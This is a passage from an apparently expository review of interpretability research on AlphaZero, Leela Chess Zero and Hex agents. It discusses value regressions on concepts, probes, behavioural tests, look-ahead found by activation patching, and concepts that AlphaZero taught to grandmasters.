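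Pálsson and Björnsson have in effect done much of this test. Their Shapley values for the formula add up to 1.000, as they should, although they don't discuss whether the fitted weights were all 1. Passing this version of the test shows little more than that the software works correctly, because a real study never has the complete list of concepts.

A more useful test would omit some terms from the fit, keeping only the six that McGrath and colleagues used for AlphaZero, and measure how far the weights move from 1. For example, if 100 extra centipawns of mobility usually come with 30 extra centipawns from the passed-pawn term, and mobility is unrelated to the other terms, omitting passed pawns should raise the mobility weight to 1.3. Repeating this with different terms removed would show which weights change most when terms are missing. Passing the formula's score through tanh first would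 make the test closer to the AlphaZero regression and show whether absolute or squared error recovers the weights more accurately.

Another version would replace the formula's terms with the Stockfish 8 terms of the same names. The Stockfish 14.1 formula includes a king safety term. If the regression still gave the Stockfish 8 version a low weight, after allowing for differences in scale, it would show that two reasonable definitions of king safety can differ enough to hide the fact that an evaluation uses it. A low weight for a neural network would then be very weak evidence that the network takes little account of king safety.

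The formula could also test the order in which concepts seem to appear during training. A researcher could multiply its score by a small number, add random noise, apply tanh and fit the regression, then repeat this with larger multipliers. This would imitate a network whose evaluations become more extreme while the relative importance of its concepts stays the same. If material still became statistically detectable before mobility, that order would come from the method rather than from learning.

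Stockfish's code contains a preset value for each piece, but an extra pawn can also change the scores for passed pawns, pawn structure and space. The fitted pawn weight includes all of these effects, so a better reference is the average change in the hand-written formula's total when a pawn is removed from the board. Pálsson and Björnsson compared their results with textbook piece values. That comparison shows whether an evaluation looks familiar, but not whether the regression recovered the right weights for the formula.

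Failing these tests would be more informative than passing them. If a regression gets the weights wrong for a formula that is a weighted sum, there is little reason to trust a regression on the same concepts for a neural network. Even if it gets the weights right, the network could combine concepts in ways that no weighted sum can reproduce. The thirteen terms already leave at least a quarter of the network's evaluation unexplained.

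## Hex, a game without material or mobility

All the regressions so far rely on concepts that chess players had already turned into numbers. The board game Hex also has strong AlphaZero-style engines, but the basic chess concepts are useless there, so the method needs new ones. The lack of known true values, one of the hardest problems in chess, is easier to deal with in Hex.

### Rules and patterns

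Two players take turns placing stones on a rhombic board of hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect one pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain of stones, and White tries to connect the other pair. Draws are impossible, and with perfect play the first player wins. Human players usually cancel that advantage with a rule that lets the second player swap sides after the opening move.

Stones never leave the board in Hex, so the players' stone counts differ by at most one. If Black moves first, the players have equal counts on Black's turn, and White has one fewer on White's turn. A regression weight on material would therefore measure only the effect of which colour is to move. Mobility is even less useful. Both players may use any empty cell, so the difference in mobility is always zero and any weight on it gives the same predictions.

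Hex players think in patterns instead. The simplest is the bridge, two stones of the same colour that are not adjacent but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one of those cells, the owner takes the other to connect the stones. *Evaluation beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied nine concepts drawn from Hex strategy guides.

| Concept | Meaning |
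|---|---|
| Bridge | Two stones that their owner can connect through either of two cells |
| Crescent, trapezoid, span | Three larger patterns that also connect stones despite any attack |
| Edge template | A stone that can reach a side of the board whatever the opponent plays |
| Ladder bottleneck | A formation with which a defender holds off an attacker, who can then only push along a row while the defender blocks each move |
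| Ladder escape | An attacker's stone already in the path of such a row, which lets the attacker break through |
| Dead cell | An empty cell that cannot affect the result, whichever colour fills it |
| Captured cells | Empty cells that one player effectively owns, because that player can make any intrusion useless |

These patterns depend on exact local arrangements, and their importance depends on the rest of the board. For example, a bridge wins the game if it completes a chain from side to side, but may be irrelevant in a corner.

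### What Lovering and colleagues tested

The agents came from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 to study how strength depends on computing power. Lovering and colleagues used one of the strongest 9×9 agents for their main results and also tested three agents with other network shapes. The main agent's network has eight layers of 512 neurons, and its search uses 64 nodes per move. Playing Black without the swap rule, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size.

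For each concept, the researchers generated boards with and without the pattern and fitted linear probes to the network's activations, using about 2,000 boards for fitting and 500 for testing. They compared each probe with a control in which the cells of every board were shuffled in the same random way. The shuffled boards contain as much information as the originals, but the patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real boards minus the accuracy on shuffled ones, so 90% on real boards and 70% on shuffled ones gives 20 points. This avoids crediting the network with information that any encoding of the board would contain. The control is imperfect because the network never saw shuffled boards in training and may process them badly for that reason alone.

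Selectivity was well above the control for all types of positive concept. Long-term concepts were clearest in the middle layers and short-term ones in the final layers. Lovering and colleagues call a concept short-term if using it is enough to win the game, usually because the stones involved already connect to the player's sides, and long-term otherwise.

Probes for short-term concepts may succeed in the final layers because they detect who is winning rather than the pattern itself. These concepts decide the game by definition, and the final layers must contain whatever the network needs to predict the winner. A probe could use that information if boards without the pattern were won less often. The same problem applies to AlphaZero's material score.

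The second experiment used behavioural tests, which examine the agent's moves in specially built positions. Lovering and colleagues placed a pattern at a random location, connected both players' stones to their sides, and added random stones to make a valid board. In the bridge test, White plays into one of the two shared cells, and Black wins if it takes the other and loses otherwise. Each concept had 100 such boards, with three random seeds.

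The tests need a forced win or loss because AlphaZero's training gives no extra reward for quick wins, in Hex as in chess. In one position, Black could end the game at once, but the search usually chose a move that formed another bridge and won a turn later. In another position, Black already had bridges guaranteeing the whole connection, and nearly every move had a value above 0.98. The agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. When the researchers left out the connection to the sides, so that the agent could win by another route, it passed fewer tests.

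The negative concepts, dead and captured cells, needed a different test. The agent played the game to its end against itself and passed only if it never filled one of these useless cells. The trained agent failed about 25% of these tests, but a single wasted move was enough to fail a whole game. The failures are also weak evidence that the agent doesn't understand the concepts, because a player who has already won or lost has nothing to lose by filling a dead cell.

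### The order of learning

The agent began to improve on the behavioural tests about halfway through training. Choices made with the search improved before the network's own move probabilities did, and both improved before probe accuracy did. According to Lovering and colleagues, the concepts first emerge through the search, and the network learns them later as it trains to match the search's choices. The two ladder concepts were exceptions. Probes could detect them easily from early in training, perhaps because ladders run along the edges and have fewer possible arrangements.

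The observed order is credible, but "discovers" may be too strong. In the bridge test, Black's correct reply completes a winning chain. A search that tries the move will find the win without a concept of a bridge, much as a chess engine can find a mate in one without a concept of king safety. The result shows that the search can play moves consistent with the concept before a probe can find the concept in the network. The exact gap between the curves also depends on what counts as an improvement on each, since one shows a pass rate and the other a probe's accuracy.

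The network began to learn the concepts before it learned which cells are neighbours. Hex's rules depend on this information, but the network starts without it. Lovering and colleagues compared the numbers that the first layer assigns to each cell and found that cells with similar numbers were increasingly likely to be neighbours. This trend started only after the first gains in the behavioural tests, and the neighbours were nearly all correct by the fifteenth of 20 checkpoints.

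Jones saved checkpoints at exponentially increasing amounts of computation, with 21 for a run that reached its limit. Lovering and colleagues list 20 for their main agent. Their figures suggest that their scale of training progress counts checkpoints, in which case "halfway" comes long before half of the computation. For example, if each checkpoint used twice as much computation as the last, the tenth would come after only about a thousandth of the total used by the twentieth.

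The percentages from the Hex and chess studies are therefore not directly comparable. AlphaZero's king safety weight starts its main rise at about 32,000 of a million training steps, which is 3% of the way through training but halfway through an exponential schedule running from 1,000 steps to a million. So the Hex concepts did not necessarily appear later than the chess ones.

### How to build a value regression for Hex

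Lovering and colleagues used probes to predict concepts from activations, and behavioural tests to record moves. They did not fit a value regression, and they mention the value output only when explaining wasted moves. No value regression for Hex seems to have been published.

Most of what such a study needs is already available. Jones released his code, models and data, and his program takes a little under three hours on one graphics card to reach perfect play on a 9×9 board. *Reinforcement Learning to Create Value and Policy Functions using Minimax Tree Search in Hex* (Takada, Iizuka and Yamamoto, 2019) also trained value functions, using a different kind of search.

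The formula could be the same as in chess, v̂ = tanh(w·c + b). The simplest concept scores would be differences between the two players' counts of patterns such as bridges, edge templates and ladder escapes. Captured cells could be counted the same way because each belongs to a player, but dead cells belong to neither, so they have no difference to compute.

Pattern counts would probably predict the value badly. Suppose Black has three bridges in each of two positions, but in one they link up across the board and Black has won, while in the other they are scattered and White has cut them off from the sides. If the other counts match, the regression must predict the same value for both. A chess regression has the same weakness with blocked and free rooks, but an extra rook usually helps at least a little, whereas an extra bridge may not help. The larger patterns can also contain bridges, so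 the counts would be correlated, as material and mobility are in chess.

Measures of the whole board avoid some of this. One is the shortest connection distance, the fewest empty cells a player would have to fill to connect their two sides if the opponent never replied. Another treats the board as an electrical circuit in which the player's stones conduct freely, empty cells resist the current, and the opponent's stones block it. Low resistance between the player's sides means there are short routes, or many routes, between them.

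The idea dates from about the same time as Shannon's chess formula. Around 1950, Shannon and E. F. Moore built an electrical resistance network to play Hex, according to the University of Alberta's computer Hex research group. Later Hex programs, including the group's own Wolve, used a circuit model as their evaluation function. These measures would therefore serve the same purpose in Hex as Stockfish's terms do in chess.

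A small example shows how the two measures differ. Suppose each empty cell has a resistance of 1, Black's chain is complete except for one gap, and it is White's turn.

| Gap in Black's chain | Shortest distance | Resistance | What White can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge with both cells empty | 1 | 0.5 | Nothing, since Black connects after either move |
| A bridge with one cell already blocked | 1 | 1 | Take the last cell and break the connection |

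An intact bridge and a connection with only one open cell have the same distance, although only the bridge is safe. Resistance distinguishes them because current can flow through both cells of the bridge. But it makes the bridge look only twice as good, when the difference is between a certain win and a broken chain. A sensible list of concepts would include distance, resistance and a few patterns, and a researcher could add them one at a time to see how much r² rises.

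The choice of positions matters at least as much as in chess. People mostly play Hex on boards larger than 9×9, so the positions would have to come from the agents' own games, preferably from many checkpoints to include weak play. As in chess, the sample should stay the same at every checkpoint, and it should include plenty of early and middle positions because the value output barely changes once the game is decided. Choosing positions by their number of stones would be safer than choosing those with a value output near even, because the value output is also what the regression predicts.

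Hex has an equivalent of the unfinished exchange in chess. When White plays into a bridge, Black's bridge count drops by one until Black replies, although the connection is still safe. These positions would lower the bridge weight, just as pending recaptures lower the queen's weight. A simple filter could remove such positions.

The network's growing confidence would be a bigger problem in Hex than in chess. Hex has no draws, so the true value of every position is +1 or −1, and the network's evaluations move towards those limits as it improves. Researchers could again divide the regression weights by the weight on one reliable concept, perhaps resistance.

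A researcher could also adapt the shuffled-board control by running a regression on counts of meaningless patterns that have as many stones and empty cells as the real ones. If those counts predicted the value nearly as well as counts of the real patterns, the weights on the real patterns would be weak evidence about Hex concepts.

### Boards with known values

Researchers often know the correct evaluation of a Hex position, but rarely that of a chess position, where they can compare AlphaZero's value output with game results or another engine's evaluation. The computer Hex research group had determined the winner after every opening move on 8×8 by 2009 and on 9×9 by 2012. In March 2013 it also used its solver to prove that opening in the centre wins on 10×10.

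A solver can work out the positions a study needs, most easily on small boards, although solving the openings doesn't supply a table of every position. In *Experiments with Hex in OpenSpiel and AlphaZero*, Daliri (2022) used MoHex this way to test AlphaZero-style agents on 6×6 and 8×8 boards. He checked whether the agents chose moves MoHex had proved winning, which was about 20 times faster than having them play each other. He did not regress the agents' values on concepts, but the same solver could supply the true values for such a study.

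With t for the true value of a position, the regression's total error splits into two parts:

t − v̂ = (t − v) + (v − v̂)

The first part is the network's error, and the second is the residual. In chess, a large residual could mean that the network encodes information the concept list omits, or that it is wrong in a way the concepts do not capture. On a solved board, the researcher can tell which by comparing v with t. If v is close to t and v̂ is not, the network encodes useful information that the list lacks.

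Fitting the concepts to t as well as v would also show whether the network gives them the right weight. Suppose players with one extra bridge truly win 80% of the positions in a sample. The average true value of these positions is 0.6, which corresponds to a bridge weight of 0.69. If the network's average value is only 0.4, its bridge weight is 0.42, so it undervalues bridges in this sample. Both fits would have to minimise squared error, for the same reason as a fit to game results.

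This comparison is fairest late in training. Weak players may fail to defend their bridges, so a low weight on bridges can be correct for an early checkpoint's own games.

On a 6×6 board, every cell is close to a side, so edge templates may matter more than on larger boards, and long ladders may hardly matter at all. Concept weights from small boards may therefore not carry over to larger ones, even though Jones found that small-board results predicted how computing power affects strength on larger boards.

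### What behavioural tests and concept weights can each tell us

A concept weight cannot show that an agent answers an attack on its bridge. The value output might rise with the number of bridges because bridges tend to accompany short connections, even if the agent could not defend one. The behavioural test removes much of this ambiguity by making the outcome of the game depend on the reply and varying the surrounding stones at random. It also tests the complete agent that plays the game, including its search.

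Tests of bridges and edge templates do not measure how much an agent values one pattern relative to the other. An agent that passes them all may value one much more, or value neither and find the moves by searching. A regression would estimate each pattern's weight in ordinary positions, where no single move decides the game. It would also examine the network alone, so search could not mask a poor evaluation.

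The two methods would be most useful if applied at the same checkpoints. A bridge reliably helps its owner only if the owner can defend it, and the value output is trained on the agent's own games. If the bridge weight rose soon after the agent began to pass the bridge test, the likely reason would be that bridges had started to help their owners win. If it rose much earlier, it would probably reflect something that merely accompanies bridges, such as a shorter distance between the sides.

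Dead cells allow a more direct check than either method. It is hard to change one concept in a chess position without disturbing others, but filling a dead cell in Hex cannot affect the winner. A researcher could take a position with two dead cells, put a black stone in one and a white stone in the other, and leave the same player to move. The true value would stay the same, so any change in the network's value output would be an error caused by those two stones. The size of the change would measure how well the network's evaluation handles dead cells. This test would not depend on whether the agent avoids wasting moves.

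## Captures and look-ahead that static concepts miss

A chess concept is static if a program can compute it from where the pieces stand, without playing out any moves. Piece counts and the six Stockfish terms in the AlphaZero regression are static. But the value of a position often depends on what the player to move can do immediately, and captures are the clearest examples.

### A level position with a queen about to fall

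Suppose White has a king on g1, a queen on e2, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on d5, a rook on f8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. All five piece-count differences are zero, so a regression on piece counts predicts a roughly level evaluation. But it is White's turn, and White's rook can take the undefended queen on d5, leaving White with a queen and a rook against a rook.

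With the invented weights from earlier (0.2 for a pawn, 1.8 for a queen and no bias), the regression predicts 0 before White captures the queen and 0.95 afterwards. A network that detects the capture would give about 0.95 one move sooner, so the residual there would be about 0.95. If the black queen were on c5 instead, where no white piece attacks it, the game would be roughly level, but the regression would still predict 0.

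| Position, with White to move | White's lead in pawns | Predicted value now | Predicted value after White's capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black's queen is safe on c5 | 0 | 0.00 | No capture available |
| Black's queen is undefended on d5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Black has just taken White's queen, and White can take Black's | −9 | −0.95 | 0.00 |

In the last two rows, the count is wrong by a whole queen because it stops one move too early.

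One of the six terms in the regression, Stockfish's threats term, could help because it covers undefended pieces. But it is small compared with the value of a queen. It can be this small because Stockfish's search normally plays the capture before applying the formula.

### Queen captures among a probe's largest errors

McGrath and colleagues found such positions by examining a probe's errors. The probe predicts Stockfish 8's total score from activations in the tenth block of the fully trained AlphaZero network, with an r² above 0.75. They inspected the positions whose squared error was above the 99.95th percentile, which would be about 15 of the 30,000 test positions.

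In 12 of these positions, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scores were all negative, meaning that its formula rated White as behind. These positions therefore resemble the last row of the table, in which White has lost a queen and is about to win one back. The journal article by McGrath and colleagues likewise describes them as positions where White can recapture the queen during an exchange.

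McGrath and colleagues do not report how often White can take Black's queen across the test set. But even if White could do so in half of all positions, 12 positions chosen at random would all allow it only about once in 4,000 tries. This was also the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint they tried, and they did not adjust the cutoff, so they were not searching for a striking example.

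The largest errors in White's favour could also arise simply because an imperfect probe pulls extreme scores towards the average. If the average score is zero and r² is 0.75, a position that Stockfish scores at −9 pawns would get a prediction of about −6.75. Such errors would tend to come from the lowest scores, whatever caused those scores. In human games, many of them probably come from unfinished queen exchanges.

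McGrath and colleagues mapped the positions so that those with similar network activations sit close together. The 12 outliers clustered on this map, so their activations have something in common. Many other clusters of extreme scores contained no outliers, so a low score alone does not seem to produce a large error.

These errors come from a probe, so the 12 positions do not directly show what the value regression fails to explain. But they suggest that, halfway through a queen exchange, the activations resemble those for positions that are better for White than the static score implies. AlphaZero computes its value output from later versions of these activations, so the value is probably also higher than a static formula would predict.

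McGrath and colleagues could check this by listing the largest residuals of the value regression in the same way. Queen captures should be common among them, because minimizing absolute error does little to reduce large errors on a minority of positions.

### Why AlphaZero's network has to judge unfinished exchanges

Stockfish searches deeper while an exchange is in progress, much as Shannon recommended, so its evaluation formula can ignore a pending recapture. AlphaZero does not extend its search this way, so McGrath and colleagues hypothesize in their journal article that its network must encode some look-ahead.

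They describe AlphaZero's search simulations as running to a fixed depth. In the published algorithm, a simulation instead stops when it reaches a position not yet in the search tree, and the network evaluates that position. The argument holds under either rule, since both can stop a simulation between a capture and the recapture.

Training on game results pushes AlphaZero's network to account for pending recaptures even without search. Its training games include positions where one side is briefly a queen down. If that side recaptures and the game is then balanced, the network learns from the result that the missing queen hardly matters in such positions.

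The network can detect a single capture without playing out moves, because a rook and an opposing queen on the same open file form a pattern on the board. AlphaZero needs several blocks to detect long-range patterns, since each calculation combines only neighbouring squares. In one set of activation patterns that McGrath and colleagues extracted, the first block showed diagonal moves of at most three squares. Another pattern, in the third block, showed how many opposing pieces could move to each square, which would help in judging an exchange.

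McGrath and colleagues' evidence for look-ahead comes from mate threats. A player faces a mate threat if the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. Probe accuracy for this concept rises throughout the network, and McGrath and colleagues infer that AlphaZero looks at least one move ahead. But many checkmates have a recognisable shape, such as a rook on the back rank against a king behind its own pawns. A network could learn these shapes without representing the move that delivers the mate.

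### Look-ahead in a single pass of Leela's network

Stronger evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied one of its networks with search switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can alter the information stored at one square and see whether the network's choice of move changes.

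The test puzzles came from a set of 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. The selection excluded puzzles that a weaker Leela network could solve, since simple patterns might suffice for those, and puzzles that the main network failed. About 22,500 remained. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

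If the network works out the checkmate before choosing the knight move, it should store information about the checkmate, perhaps at h4. Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They altered the puzzle slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the solution was spoiled for the main network but the weaker one was hardly affected. They then ran the original puzzle again, replacing the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered puzzle.

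In layer 10, doing this at the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 other squares tested in each puzzle, which excluded the altered square and the first move's landing square, reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

Two further experiments also suggest that the network looks ahead. Transformers move information between squares through attention, and one attention component often carried information from the landing square of the player's second move to that of the first. That connection is one number among about 1.5 million, yet setting it to zero reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the landing square of the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for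 a probe on a network with random parameters.

The patching results are more convincing than probes alone because they show that the information affects the output. However, they apply to difficult puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. The puzzle selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, compared with 47% before filtering, and the effects were weaker in the remaining 17%.

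Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play per puzzle, so they could not say whether Leela compares alternative lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela considers several lines and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. This behaviour varied greatly between positions. A regression with fixed weights would struggle to account for this, because look-ahead could change Leela's evaluation greatly in one position and hardly at all in another with the same concept scores.

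All these measurements concern the choice of move. Leela's value output uses the same main network, so information about future moves is available to it. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Leela design in which the value calculation starts by averaging the final activations over all 64 squares. But the value need not depend on the information about future moves.

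The patching experiment could be adapted to test this. A researcher would fit a regression to Leela's value output, select puzzles in which the value is much higher than the regression predicts, and replace the activations at the square where the player's second move lands. If the value fell towards the regression's prediction, and fell less when other squares were patched, part of the residual would come from look-ahead.

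### Solutions that the final layers override

Look-ahead does not always determine Leela's move. For each layer, Sandmann and colleagues removed the contributions of all later layers to find which move the same network would choose if the calculation ended there. They found many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, in which the correct move was the top choice after an intermediate layer but not in the final output.

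Using filters based on those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to find the rest of the solution once the correct first move had been played. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead.

Look-ahead was still present in the puzzles the network failed to solve. Patching the landing square of the player's second move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could predict that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. So the network had information about the winning continuation but played a different move.

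To look for the reason, Sandmann and colleagues calculated the measure described earlier, the average change in a Stockfish 8 term over the possible moves, at each layer. For a term c and a layer ℓ, it is

Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) · [c(s′) − c(s)]

Here π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ assigns to move m, which changes position s into s′. The table shows an invented example for the safety of the player's own king, in centipawns.

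| Move | Change in king safety | Probability in a middle layer | Probability in the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | −40 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Defensive move | +20 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Neutral move | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average change | | −22 | +4 |

The moves and their king safety scores are the same in both layers, so the rise from −22 to +4 comes entirely from the change in probabilities.

Leela's early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to moves that protected Leela's king and reduced the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solutions. This preference would usually be sensible, since most sacrifices in ordinary games are bad.

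This measure also uses static concepts and looks only one move ahead. Capturing a defended pawn with a queen counts as gaining material, because the calculation stops before the opponent takes the queen. The averages can show that later layers favour moves with safer immediate results, but not whether the network rates those moves as safer after the opponent's reply.

The earlier steering experiment, which made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, provides more direct evidence. With the shift applied in layer 13, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

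The same shift solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved before. An override cannot explain these, because there was no earlier solution to restore. The shift may therefore work partly by making the network favour forcing moves in general, which tend to solve puzzles. This weakens the case that safety preferences in particular caused the forgetting, though they could still be one of the causes.

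The value output seems less affected than the choice of move. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the value was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network chose. But that comparison starts after the move has been played, one step closer to the win, so it does not show that the network gave the original puzzle position a high enough value.

The forgotten puzzles suggest that a value regression should not treat look-ahead and static concepts as two separate amounts to be added. Leela's later layers appear to weigh a calculated line against general preferences, and which matters more depends on the position. A king safety weight fitted to ordinary positions would describe the usual balance but could be misleading when a sacrifice works.

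### Adding tactical concepts to the regression

McGrath and colleagues wrote programs for 116 concepts beyond Stockfish's terms, including whether each side can capture the other's queen, whether there is a mate threat, and various forks and pins. A fork is an attack on two pieces at once, and a pinned piece shields a more valuable one behind it. They probed the network for these concepts but left them out of the value regressions. A regression on 100,000 positions could easily include a few dozen of them. Monroe and colleagues report that their chess networks learn features matching forks and pins.

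Their programs calculate queen captures separately for each player, but the value regression used differences between the players' scores. It therefore had to give a threat by one player the same weight as the same threat by the other, with the opposite sign. Whose threat it is matters because the player to move can carry it out immediately, whereas the opponent has to wait and may lose the chance.

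Suppose a threat to take a queen is worth 0.95 to the player to move and nothing to the opponent, because the threatened queen can move away. A regression on the difference between the two players' threats must predict some value t when the player to move has the threat and −t when the opponent has it. If the two cases are equally common, the average absolute error is 0.475 for every t from 0 to 0.95. A weight of zero fits as well as any other in that range, so the regression may appear to show that threats to queens don't affect the network's evaluation. With a separate input for each player, the regression could fit both cases exactly.

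Even then, "can capture the queen" covers captures with very different results.

| White's capture of Black's queen | Net gain in pawns |
|---|---|
| A rook takes an undefended queen | 9 |
| A rook takes a defended queen, and Black recaptures | 4 |
| A queen takes a defended queen, and Black recaptures | 0 |

A single weight cannot match all three. The fork concepts have a similar problem: the program for knight forks checks that the knight attacks two more valuable pieces and is not pinned, but not whether a pawn can take the knight.

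Chess programmers have long had a better tool, static exchange evaluation. It considers the captures on one square, with each side using its least valuable available piece first and stopping when another capture would lose material. The ordinary material count becomes correct in both capture positions at the start of this section if we add the best exchange result for the player to move. The lead becomes 9 when the black queen is undefended, and 0 when White can win back a lost queen.

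Despite its name, this calculation is a very small search and so is not static in the sense used here. It plays out captures and lets each side choose when to stop. It still fails in the puzzle where White gives up a knight on g6, because it counts the knight as lost and never reaches the checkmate. The mate-threat concept would not help either, because the checkmate becomes possible only after Black takes the knight.

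| Concept | What a program has to play out |
|---|---|
| Piece counts | Nothing |
| A queen can be captured | One move |
| Mate threat | Each move by the opponent, and every possible escape |
| Exchange evaluation | A series of captures on one square |
| Search of all captures | Captures anywhere on the board until none is worth making |
| Full search | All promising moves and replies, to a chosen depth |

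McGrath and colleagues define "concept" so broadly that every row counts as one, including the result of a full search. A more useful boundary is the point where the program has to choose the best moves for both sides, because computing the concept then involves a search, even if a short one.

A short search can still express a human idea. When players say a queen is hanging, they mean the opponent can take it for free, and exchange evaluation measures much of that. But the score from a deep Stockfish search would probably predict AlphaZero's value very well without explaining it. The score combines long calculations with judgements of material, king safety and everything else in the final positions, so its regression weight would show only that two strong engines tend to evaluate positions similarly.

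The sensible approach is to add the concepts in order of how much look-ahead they need, recording r² on held-out positions after each addition. McGrath and colleagues did not publish even the starting r². A large rise after adding exchange evaluation would show that simple captures account for much of the residual, and a further rise after adding a search of all captures would suggest that longer combinations also matter. It would also help to report results separately for positions with and without a profitable capture. If r² stayed low in positions without one, unfinished exchanges could not be the main reason for the poor fit, and researchers would have to look for deeper tactics or for concepts that people have not named.

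## AlphaZero concepts outside the human list

A value regression can attribute an engine's evaluation only to concepts that researchers include in it, so to find an idea that no player has described, researchers have to start from the network instead of a list of known concepts.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach it to four grandmasters. They described the work in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, and a 2025 journal article, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

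### Separating good lines of play from bad ones

AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues paired the preferred line with lines that the search had rated lower, and recorded the network's activations at each position. They then looked for a direction v, a list of weights with one weight per activation, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

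Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of a rejected line. Among the directions that meet every condition, the researchers chose the one whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values, which sets most weights to zero. The fit also needs a minimum margin, because an all-zero direction would otherwise qualify.

Suppose there are only three activations, with values (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) in the rejected one. The direction (0, 1, 0) separates the lines, with scores of 5 and 3. The direction (0, 0, −1) also separates them, with scores of −1 and −4, and one of these directions may do so only by coincidence. Schut and colleagues reduced such coincidences by adding rejected lines that branch off later in the preferred continuation. In some cases they also reversed the inequality, requiring the rejected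 line to score higher, since a good plan may prevent something.

An example from Schut and colleagues shows why a list of static concepts could miss something AlphaZero uses. White's queen and rooks are near a weakened black king, and most players would capture on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, which the article describes as the only way to keep White's advantage. The retreat reduces the pressure on Black's king, so a regression with a positive king safety weight would probably rate White's position as worse. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but they warn that any label oversimplifies it.

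Schut and colleagues then kept a candidate direction only if it was teachable, meaning that another AI agent without the concept improved at similar positions after training on examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, so only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both.

The novelty test used the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games. A direction in those activations counted as novel if the main patterns of activation from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than those from human games. Passing this test doesn't show that people lack the concept, because games record what people played and not everything they understand. A grandmaster might understand a long queen manoeuvre but rarely get the chance to use it.

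Schut and colleagues concentrated on two late layers where activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent ways than those from grandmaster games. One of these layers is in the part of the network that calculates move probabilities. A concept from that layer could affect which move AlphaZero prefers without affecting its value output, and it would then not be part of the residual from regressing that output on human concepts.

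### Four grandmasters

The students were four top grandmasters, among them current and former world champions. They solved puzzles that illustrated the selected concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The score is the share of puzzles in which the player chose AlphaZero's move. The last column assumes that three players had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16, because the percentages then match whole numbers of puzzles.

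| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

All four players improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. On these counts, the group went from 13 of 52 puzzles correct to 24 of 52, a gain of 21 percentage points. If the puzzles were independent, the 95% interval for that gain would be about 3 to 39 points. The real uncertainty is greater because several puzzles shared a concept and each player attempted many of them.

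The players may also have improved for reasons other than learning the concepts. The second set of puzzles could have been easier, or the players could have become used to the format. AlphaZero's solutions might have shown them that the answer is often a quiet, unnatural-looking move, which would help on any puzzle of this type. The study had no comparison group to rule out these explanations. A good comparison group would have studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles from directions that failed the teachability test. If those players improved just as much, they would have learned something about AlphaZero's style but not necessarily a particular concept.

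Schut and colleagues report that the discovered concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles, so even a real gain would not mean that the concepts were wholly new to the players. This familiarity would help a grandmaster learn them quickly, and it suggests that people may have more trouble recognizing when an idea applies than understanding the idea.

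### Checking the method on Stockfish's concepts

No one knows the correct answer for a concept that people lack, so Schut and colleagues also tested the method on labeled concepts. The directions recovered Stockfish's bishop score for one side much better than the difference between the two sides' scores. A random direction would get about half of the test's comparisons right, so the lowest score for the differences, 0.4, is no better than guessing.

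The differences are the more relevant test for a value regression, because its inputs are differences of this kind. If the method can miss a concept that Stockfish's programmers wrote down, it can also miss an unknown one, so a failure to find a new concept would be weak evidence that none exists. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that a linear method may overlook concepts that the network represents nonlinearly. The good scores are limited evidence too, because they come from labelled static concepts, whereas the concepts in the grandmaster study came from whole lines of play without labels.

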